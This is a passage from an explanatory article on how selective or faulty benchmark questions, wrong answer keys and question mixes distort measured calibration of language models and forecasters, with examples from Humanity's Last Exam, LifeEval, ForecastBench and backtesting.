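| 5% | 79 | 38% |
| 1% | 40 | 76% |

Requiring several models to fail has a similar effect. The models rarely all make a real mistake on the same question, but when the answer key is wrong, all of their correct answers are marked wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If just 5% of the 70,000 had involved a wrong key, and all of those had passed, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%, before any human review.

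A few per cent is a realistic starting rate for wrong reference answers. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to check 100 TruthfulQA questions, the researcher disagreed with the reference answer on 7. The team suspects that some of these disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes, and about half of the benchmark had already been through a filter.

Wrong keys can also make a model look overconfident when the questions were filtered with an unrelated model. Suppose a second model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It would still look well calibrated on the 224 questions if every key were correct. With 30 wrong keys, it is marked right on about 155 of the 194 correctly keyed questions and on none of the other 30. Its measured accuracy is therefore 69%, so it looks overconfident by 11 points.

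The distortion is especially clear at high confidence. A selection ratio of 4 alone lowers a calibrated model's measured accuracy at 99% confidence only to 96%, but if 3% of the answer keys are also wrong, it falls to 86%. A surprisingly high error rate at near-certain confidence may therefore come from poor calibration or from mistakes in the answer keys.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the answer key. They accepted 668 questions without changes. Experts repaired and rechecked another 1,143, some of which had faults only in the worked solution. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because settling them would have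 needed unstated assumptions, more specialised knowledge or agreement that the experts couldn't reach.

One question was about which part of the brain was damaged in a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer key listed the reticular formation, and the corrected key lists the midbrain. A model that had confidently answered "midbrain" would have been marked wrong under the original key and looked overconfident.

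Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the original and revised versions of the text-only questions. They report average accuracy gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, and 30 to 40 on questions where the problem or answer had been faulty. For seven of the models they also list calibration error:

| Model | Accuracy, whole exam | Calibration error, whole exam | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
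|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55 → 46 | 14% → 48% | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% → 38% | 66 → 57 | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |
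| Average | 31% → 40% | 56 → 47 | 14% → 48% | 71 → 37 |

On average, accuracy on the whole exam rose by 9 points and calibration error fell by 9. On the revised questions, accuracy rose by 34 points and calibration error fell by 34. The models were about as confident as before, but more of their answers were marked correct. By this estimate, faulty questions and answer keys caused about a sixth of the calibration error on the original exam.

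The table also contains a sign that the filter had selected for questions with wrong keys. The overall gains imply that the revised questions made up about a quarter of the text-only exam, which means the models averaged about 37% on the questions whose wording and answer stayed the same. They averaged 48% on the revised questions after repair, so the questions that had been faulty were easier than the rest. A filter would produce this pattern because it would keep a question with a correct key only if the question was hard for the models, but it could keep an easy question if the key was wrong.

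Another possible explanation is that the repairs favoured the models' answers. Models proposed some of the corrections and helped to audit them, and a question that strong models kept failing could be sent back to experts for that reason. Reviewers were less likely to notice a wrong key that matched the models' answers. Such checking mostly finds errors that had lowered models' scores, so it can inflate accuracy and make calibration look better than it is. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by giving experts the final decision and refusing to treat agreement among models as proof.

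The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max gained 8 points on the whole exam, slightly less than average, so the revisions don't seem to have favoured it.

Other people had already found many errors in the exam. Zhai and colleagues cite a public collection of error claims, an audit posted on Reddit, and a July 2025 audit by Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the title of White's audit, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Zhai and colleagues also found many errors, though their figures aren't directly comparable. Among the biology and medicine questions they didn't accept at the first stage, reviewers judged the answer wrong in 38%.

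### Ambiguous questions

Some questions that models fail have no single right answer. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, warn that searching for examples where a person disagrees with a model may turn up too many ambiguous ones, and that then keeping only examples on which several people agree may leave too few ambiguous ones. They found that a model trained only on examples collected this way was much more overconfident than one trained on ordinary examples, especially on ambiguous inputs. Because their experiment was about training, it doesn't show how such examples distort a test.

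Phang and colleagues also looked at test sets. Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and the majority label was used as the correct answer. The labellers agreed less on the examples that survived filtering, and less still when the filter model was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Scoring a model against the majority label treats all three cases alike. If three of the five people chose one label and the model chose another, the model's answer counts as an error.

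On Humanity's Last Exam, ambiguity was more common in some subjects than others. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at the first stage, reviewers judged 37% of the maths answers to be wrong. In physics and engineering, they couldn't tell whether the answer was right for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of these questions.

Models are sometimes less confident when a question is badly worded. When Zhai and colleagues repaired errors in the wording, mean confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest using low confidence to find questions that need checking, but the rise is small, so the signal would be weak. This method also can't find a wrong key for a clear question, because the model never sees the key and the error doesn't affect its confidence.

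### How much the filter could explain

After the repairs, the seven models still had an average calibration error of 47 points. Some of that may come from the 689 uncertain questions, which remain in the revised exam. The rest is a mix of real overconfidence and the effect of the original filter.

The selection ratios allow a rough estimate of how much overconfidence the filter could account for. The models' mean confidence was about 87%, calculated by adding their average calibration error to their average accuracy. Suppose a model gave every answer at that confidence and was perfectly calibrated before filtering. With the ratio of 1.3 found for GPT-J on TruthfulQA, accuracy on the filtered questions would be 84%, so the filter would account for only 3 points of the 47-point gap between confidence and accuracy. With the ratio of 5.6 from the Instagram-trained classifier, accuracy would be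 54% and the filter would account for 33 points. With a ratio of 10, the lowest consistent with the MNLI result, accuracy would be 40% and the filter would account for the whole gap.

We therefore can't tell from the older studies how much of the error on Humanity's Last Exam is real. The exam's filter was much stricter than the one in SimpleQA Verified, which suggests a ratio well above 1.1. But the filtering models were much weaker than the ones Zhai and colleagues tested, which should reduce the bias. The high ratios from MNLI and ImageNet-A also partly reflect ordinary difficulty.

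## Are language models overconfident on questions nobody chose by their answers?

Many language models are overconfident on these questions, but how overconfident they are varies widely between models and kinds of question. The best evidence comes from tests whose questions come from a rule or a table of data, because no author can favour surprising answers and no filter removes the questions that models get right.

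### LifeEval: guessing how long people live

Michael and colleagues built a test of this kind called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age.

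One question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. A model guesses that he will die at 78 and is 35% confident that this is within five years of the correct age, so it is right if he dies at 73 to 83. Suppose 68% of men who reach 25 also reach 73, and 3.4% of those die at 73. Then 0.68 × 0.034, or 2.3%, of men who reach 25 die at 73. Adding the figures for all eleven ages gives the probability that the guess is right. If the total is 29%, the model is overconfident by 6 points on this question.

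In symbols, let $g$ be the guess, $r$ the allowed error in years, $S_i$ the chance that the person reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age after reaching it:

$$\text{probability that the guess is right} = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i$$

The model's score on the question is this probability, so it doesn't depend on when any particular man died. LifeEval has 808 questions, which is the number of possible combinations of 101 ages, two sexes and four ranges, so the researchers seem to have used them all.

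Nobody can predict a stranger's death well, since even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. The last column of the table shows how fast overconfidence grows as the best possible accuracy falls. If a model made good guesses but gave the same confidence every time, the value in that column would be about 10.

| Model | Mean probability of being right | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error | Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty |
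|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | **54.2%** | **53.5%** | **3.7** | **1.7** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| **Chat models** | **52.8%** | **66.5%** | **15.0** | **7.3** |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
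| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 | 10.0 |

All the models except the smallest Llama guessed about equally well, and close to the limit, so their calibration differed almost entirely because they stated different levels of confidence. The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were not overconfident on average, and neither were the German students who compared randomly drawn cities. The chat models were overconfident by about 14 points. Claude Haiku 3 was no more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

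Averaged over all eleven models, confidence in being within one year was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the easier 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the first range to the second, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by only 46.

This is a hard-easy effect without any selection on the answer. Psychologists have argued over how much of the effect in people comes from the way researchers measure it, but one of the main suspected causes is absent here. The difficulty of each question comes from the life tables, so a lucky or unlucky run of answers can't make a question look easy or hard. The ends of the confidence scale may contribute a little, but they are unlikely to account for 25 points. Michael and colleagues think the effect occurs because confidence follows accuracy only loosely. The correlation between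 stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

In early 2025, calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam were at least 73 points. On LifeEval's one-year questions, where the success rate was similar, overconfidence was only about 25 points. The exam's filter may explain part of the difference, but the LifeEval questions are also obviously hard, since a guess about when someone dies is unlikely to be right to within a year.

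Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning behind every answer for signs of recall. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, so their good calibration may partly reflect recall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better guide because its answers to 692 questions showed no evidence of recall, and its calibration error on those was only 3.7 points. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only answers with no sign of memorised figures.

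### The same models on ready-made questions

The study's overall average of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy hides large differences between its six question sets. These are the means over the eleven models for LifeEval and four of the ready-made sets:

| Question set | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
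| True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

(In the sixth set, models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false.)

LifeEval had the lowest success rate of the five sets but far less overconfidence than the logic puzzles, so difficulty alone doesn't determine the result. On the puzzles, four models were right at least 95% of the time. The other seven were right on 29% to 45%, with confidence between 64% and 90%. Their confidence apparently didn't reflect the errors in their reasoning, whereas on LifeEval the allowed range gave some indication of how likely they were to be right. Exam writers also try to make wrong options tempting, which may add to the overconfidence. The researchers dropped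 every puzzle that any model failed to answer in a usable form, leaving only 86 of 230, so the figure for the puzzles is rough.

### Questions built from facts by logical rules

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had a program write the questions. It took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and combined them by fixed rules. For example, from the fact that Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, it can derive that the opposite statement is false. Other rules reverse a relationship or chain several facts together. Five models answered about 10,000 of the resulting yes-or-no questions, and people recruited online answered questions from a subset of 2,000:

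| Answerer | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 |

The models' confidence was roughly 20 to 60 points too high, and it barely reflected the differences in their accuracy. People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but much less confident. Errors in the answer keys would have lowered people's scores too, so they are a poor explanation for the difference.

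The questions are still not a neutral sample. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so something about them must have misled it systematically, perhaps their wording or an uneven mix of yes and no answers. The method for generating them also came from earlier work on detecting hallucinations in language models, so the researchers picked a kind of question likely to cause models trouble, even though nobody picked individual questions for their answers. Drawing questions at random within a topic doesn't make the topic representative, which was also a problem with the choice of voting rates in the study of US states.

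Sun and colleagues also found that the models' overconfidence grew as their stated confidence fell. A line fitted to GPT-4o's answers gives 80% accuracy at 100% confidence but only about 54% at 90%. People had similar accuracy at 100% confidence, with 81% of their answers right. But their overconfidence shrank as their confidence fell, and at 50% confidence they were right 54% of the time. Nearly all the models' confidence ratings were in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so a small drop in stated confidence could mean a large drop in accuracy.

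### Asking for confidence before the answer

Another comparison with people suggests that some of this overconfidence comes from how researchers ask. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three models ready-made science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, as people are, but their confidence changed less with difficulty. That last difference is less certain because the figures for people came from an older study with different questions.

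GPT-4o answered 35% of the expert chemistry questions correctly, with a calibration error of 49 points when it gave its confidence with each answer. The error was 31 points when it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, and 16 points when it only predicted its score out of ten, with its answers collected separately. The questions were the same throughout, so their selection can't explain the drop in error.

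Predicting a score without answering didn't help everywhere. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right, and its error there rose from 1 point to 17. That error must be largely underconfidence, because a model with 90% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 10 points.

### Tests of newer models

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) built a nearly representative question set for *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They listed every valid combination of topic, country, sex and similar variables in four collections of health, personality and job data, removed groups with too few people, and drew 100 questions at random from each collection. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each gave an estimate and a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time.

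The models' ranges contained the correct answer only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and under 10% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting models reason for longer made no consistent difference. People's ranges are also far too narrow, so these figures shouldn't be compared with results from two-choice questions. The prompt's wording may also have lowered the figures, because the example prompt uses the term "95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as the sampling error of a survey instead of its own uncertainty about the answer.

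A random sample of questions can also stop being random when models skip some of them. At its lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, compared with 24% when it answered every question. Hobor and colleagues found that models that skipped many questions tended to answer the easier ones.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, used a similar method with 178 statistics. Their prompt told models to express uncertainty about the true average. Models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about jobs and pay. The selection of questions was not quite neutral here either. For a question such as the average weight of adults with diabetes, the researchers required the condition to shift the overall average by at least 5%. This excluded cases in which the condition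 hardly matters, where a model that assumes small differences would have done well.

More recent systems have the same trouble with ranges. In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a computer program generates fictional situations with matching data, and models write code to estimate the effect of one thing on another. All twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did worse on ranges than on the other skills tested. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, on an exam modelled on real research and on a deliberately harder one. Three-quarters of the misses were ranges centred near the true effect but too narrow to include it. The models calculated many of these answers from data, so the misses may be partly due to their choice of statistical method rather than to misjudging what they know.

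Like LifeEval, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on cases where the exact probabilities are known. It generates short case descriptions, such as a company that may default on its debts, from rules that include chance, then compares 16 models' stated probabilities with the true ones. It measures the size of the errors but not their direction, so it can't show whether the models were overconfident. The paper also shows that even a perfect forecaster gets a calibration error above zero on a finite set of cases, because outcomes rarely match their probabilities exactly. LifeEval's scores don't include this chance error, so the small errors of its best models are more meaningful.

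Some recent models show little overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated and became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried, while GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident and 82% right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of the hand-written test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, so even questions meant to expose failures don't make every model look overconfident. One category asked for facts that models couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The stronger models reported 25% confidence, the level of chance, but guessed right more often than that. The true answers may have been more typical than the wrong options the author invented, which would be a form of selection in the models' favour.

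### Why the average depends on the mix

The eleven models' average overconfidence of 7 points on LifeEval depends on how many questions of each difficulty the researchers included. If they had used only one-year questions, the models would have been overconfident by 25 points. If they had used three 20-year questions for every one-year question and no others, the models would have been underconfident by about 2.5 points. A rule for generating questions prevents anyone from favouring surprising answers, but researchers still have to choose how difficult the questions are.

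Likewise, the figures of 20 to 60 points show only that the models were overconfident on the logical questions. People also ask chatbots for recipes, tax rules and bug fixes. Chatbots almost always get some of these everyday questions right and often get others wrong, but none of these studies measured the proportions. Estimating overconfidence in everyday use would require a random sample of the questions people ask.

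## Are forecasting questions free of the problem if nobody knows the answer yet?

Forecasting questions avoid the worst of the problem. Nobody knows the result of next month's election, so an author can't choose a question about it for its surprising answer. If a forecaster's probabilities already reflect whatever guided the author's choice, an unusual mix of questions won't change the calibration curve. But authors prefer events that are uncertain, in the news or fun to bet on, and these can happen more or less often than other events. A forecaster who doesn't adjust for that will be miscalibrated.

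### Who picks the questions, and why

Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, also runs tournaments for AI systems. In early 2026 it released 327 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and a possible stock market listing by OpenAI. Ten professional forecasters answered 100 of them, which Metaculus drew largely at random. The draw made the comparison between people and AI fairer, but Metaculus had still chosen all 327 questions.

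Questions on prediction markets follow the interests of the bettors. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" The gym question is an exception to the rule that authors can't choose questions based on the outcome, because its author knows their own plans and can even decide the outcome after seeing the bets.

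Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with exceptional track records. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, its clients ask about new geopolitical situations where data are scarce, and nobody would hire such a team to predict next month's temperature in some city.

### How often the answer is yes

About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed have resolved "no". Many forecasting questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. In a 2025 tournament for AI systems, Metaculus asked whether Harvard would lose its tax-exempt status by July and whether a coup would succeed in Africa or Latin America. Only 25 of the 113 yes-or-no questions resolved "yes", according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026).

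Splitting a question into parts also produces more "no" answers. If a market on an election with ten candidates becomes ten yes-or-no questions, nine of them must resolve "no".

The share can change quickly. In a forum comment, Dubrawski quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, who noticed during the Covid-19 pandemic that "yes" answers had become much more common. The table also includes Murphy's counts for market questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark described below:

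| Questions | Share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, long-run average | about 30% |
| Metaculus, 1 March to 10 July during the pandemic | 54% |
| Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2025 | 22% |
| Metaculus AI tournament, early 2026 | 33% |
| ForecastBench questions from Manifold, autumn 2025 | 18% |
| ForecastBench questions from Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 15% |
| ForecastBench questions from Polymarket, autumn 2025 | 11% |

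Murphy counted only questions that had resolved by April 2026. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that including questions settled before their deadlines can raise the share of "yes" answers.

Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated on questions of which 30% resolve "yes", then moves to a set where only 12% do, the overall share for Murphy's market questions. When they know nothing about a question they still say 30%, and they are 18 points too high. Evidence about a particular question doesn't remove the error. If the evidence is as informative as before, the true odds of "yes" are the forecaster's odds multiplied by a constant, where $b$ is the old share of "yes" answers and $b'$ the new one:

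$$\text{true odds} = \text{forecast odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here the constant is about 0.32. For a move to the pandemic questions, where 54% resolved "yes", it is about 2.7:

| Forecast probability of "yes" | Actual share, 12% set | Actual share, 54% set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 41% |
| 30% | 12% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 73% |
| 80% | 56% | 92% |

The same mistake can look like underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on which answer the forecaster favors. A 20% forecast means 80% confidence in "no". On the 12% set, "no" is correct for 93% of the questions given that forecast, so the forecaster looks underconfident. "Yes" is correct for only 56% of the questions given an 80% forecast, so the forecaster looks overconfident on those. The formula works like a selection ratio, even though nobody knew any outcomes when choosing the questions.

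A forecaster can also benefit from a skewed set of questions without knowing much. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* that the models they tested tended to guess that most events wouldn't happen. That guess takes no skill, but it is often right on prediction datasets.

### A system that wrote 1,499 questions

The company FutureSearch has automated the writing of questions about events whose outcomes aren't yet known. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents with web access read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025. Other agents rated each question for quality, clarity and whether an agent could later determine the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, and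 removing duplicates left 1,499. Rejecting about nine in ten questions didn't by itself skew the test, because the agents didn't know the outcomes.

All the questions had deadlines by the end of December 2025, and agents looked up the outcomes in January. The answer was "yes" for 29.1% of them, close to the usual share on Metaculus.

Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters rate 149 of the system's questions. The forecasters accepted about 75%, and found 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert also settled 100 questions by hand and found three that should have been annulled because the required data weren't available. The automated system had handled four of the 100 wrongly. The researchers estimate from this that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the resolutions correct. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, compared with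 the 3% that should have been annulled here, but with only 100 checked, the system's true rate could be just as high.

Five models then forecast the outcomes from web research done in October. The last column is the square root of the calibration figure that Bosse and colleagues report, which makes it an RMS calibration error:

| Forecaster | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 11 points |
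| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 13 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 16 points |
| Someone who says 29% every time | 0.207 | 0 points |

The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, which was 8 to 13 points above the actual rate of "yes" answers. That gap accounts for a good part of their calibration error. The models may have used a higher base rate than these questions had, or misread the evidence.

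On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received forecasts on related subquestions. The whole gain came from calibration, where the error fell from 16 points to 9. The model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions asking whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". News articles often report such plans, so a system that writes questions from the news will produce many of these questions. A forecaster who takes official plans at face value will be overconfident on them, much as people are when a familiar cue misleads them in a quiz. But this overconfidence is real, because the forecaster would make the same mistake about any other announced plan.

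### ForecastBench

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) built *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that asks only about events whose outcomes are not yet known. Its market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a platform run by the research organisation RAND. They prefer heavily traded questions, which tend to be better written, and use a language model to remove poor ones. They create the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five sources, for instance asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

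The collection is far from an even sample of world events. In the table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,353 of 6,402 questions concern security and defence, and 3,220 of those come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. Sport makes up 468 of the 914 questions from Polymarket. Karger and colleagues limit the skew by drawing equal numbers from each source, but that gives a question from a small source a much better chance of selection. These are the figures for the dataset questions, with the shares from Murphy's sample of 40 per source:

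| Data source | Subject | Questions available | Share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Armed conflict and protests | 3,220 | 12.5% |
| Yahoo! Finance | Share prices | 509 | 32.5% |
| Wikipedia | Vaccines, chess ratings, swimming records | 428 | 22.5% |
| FRED | Economic indicators | 166 | 57.5% |
| DBnomics | Temperatures in France | 52 | 87.5% |

With equal numbers from each source, about 43% of the answers are "yes". If the benchmark drew in proportion to the questions available, the share would be about 18%. Neither mix is the natural one. (Murphy seems to have counted each question once in these shares. Most dataset questions had several resolution dates, and over all of them 35% of the answers were "yes".)

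The templates also affect the share of questions that resolve "yes". Half of the ACLED questions in Murphy's sample asked whether conflict would rise more than tenfold, and none of those resolved "yes", compared with a quarter of the questions about any increase at all. All five questions about whether a swimmer would still hold a world record resolved "yes", but all five would have resolved "no" if the template had asked whether the swimmer would lose it.

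Calibration tests are also less reliable when the outcomes of their questions share causes. Whether a share price will rise is so hard to predict that 50% is about the best forecast. In one round of ForecastBench, 20% of Murphy's share-price questions resolved "yes", and in the next, two weeks later, 45% did. Someone who said 50% every time would have looked 30 points off in the first round and 5 points off in the second. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so 20 questions about them provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

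### Results by question type

ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July an AI system from the company Cassi had passed superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions. The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

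Another problem with market questions is that entrants can see the market price. A model that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated regardless of what it knows about the event. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August no entrant had clearly beaten the price it was given.

Scores on the two types aren't comparable. Murphy's AI system scored 84 on market questions and 63 on dataset questions. A forecaster who answered every question with the share of "yes" answers in its group would have scored about 68 and 52. Most of the 21-point difference therefore appears even without any knowledge of individual events.

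Calibration may also vary by topic. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 25 market questions in each of six fields. Without news articles to consult, GPT-5 had an expected calibration error of 9 points on geopolitics, 17 on politics and 26 on sport. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors on the same fields were 12, 25 and 33 points. With news articles, GPT-5's error fell to 12 points on politics but rose to 16 on geopolitics.

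These differences are less reliable than they look. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 25 answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, and a tester sorted them into five equal bins, chance alone would produce an error of about 17 points.

Some of the figures also suggest a scoring problem. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions, yet its Brier score was 0.40. A forecaster who is right that often and always gives the chosen answer at least a 50% chance can't score worse than 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence but didn't make clear whether the confidence applied to that answer or to "yes". If a model correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence and the researchers read this as an 85% chance of "yes", they would have given a good forecast a very bad score.

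### One hundred cardinals

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions determines what a calibration score rewards. Suppose 100 cardinals are about to elect one of themselves as pope, and a test has a question for each cardinal on whether he will be chosen. A forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 1% chance. Exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

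A second forecaster, who follows Church politics, gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners wins. So 20% of the 10% forecasts come true, and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. The expected calibration error is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 1 percentage point, compared with zero for the forecaster who knows nothing. Yet the second forecaster is far more useful and has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

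The second forecaster's 10% forecasts were bound to show an error in a single election, because the share of the five front-runners who become pope is either 0% or 20%. If front-runners won half of a long series of elections, the 10% forecasts would come true 10% of the time. The first forecaster gets a perfect score whoever wins, because the test includes every cardinal and one of them has to win.

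Now suppose the author asks only about the five front-runners, as a prediction market might, because few people want to bet on the others. The author still doesn't know who will win:

| Questions asked | Winner | Error of the forecaster who says 1% | Error of the informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cardinals | A front-runner | 0 points | 1 point |
| Five front-runners | A front-runner | 19 points | 10 points |
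| Five front-runners | Someone else | 1 point | 10 points |

Over many elections in which one of the front-runners wins half the time, the informed forecaster would be perfectly calibrated on the shorter test. The other forecaster's probabilities would be 9 points too low, because 1% is the base rate for all cardinals and the author asked only about the most likely ones.

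## What goes wrong when forecasting questions are written or chosen after the event?

When researchers write or choose forecasting questions after the event, a question's presence in the test can give away its answer. Questions written from later news can also include too many surprising events. A calibrated forecaster may then look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the researchers built the test.

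Researchers take these risks because waiting for outcomes is slow. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of a question about British economic growth dated 1 July 2026. The official figure was due on 13 August, so testing it live would have taken six weeks. A backtest gives a score at once, and developers can reuse the same questions to test later models.

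Good ready-made questions are also scarce. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, examined a collection of 50,343 questions that other researchers had gathered from five forecasting sites. Only 21,149 had resolved, and 5,516 remained after those researchers filtered them for quality. This scarcity is one reason to generate new questions from news reports.

A backtest also has to hide later information from the forecaster, and search engines do this badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter and still found pages with major clues from after the cutoff for 71% of 393 questions (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). The problems below would remain even if date filters worked perfectly, because they come from the questions themselves.

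### Questions that could have only one answer

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include the question because her death in 2022 settled the answer as "no". But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

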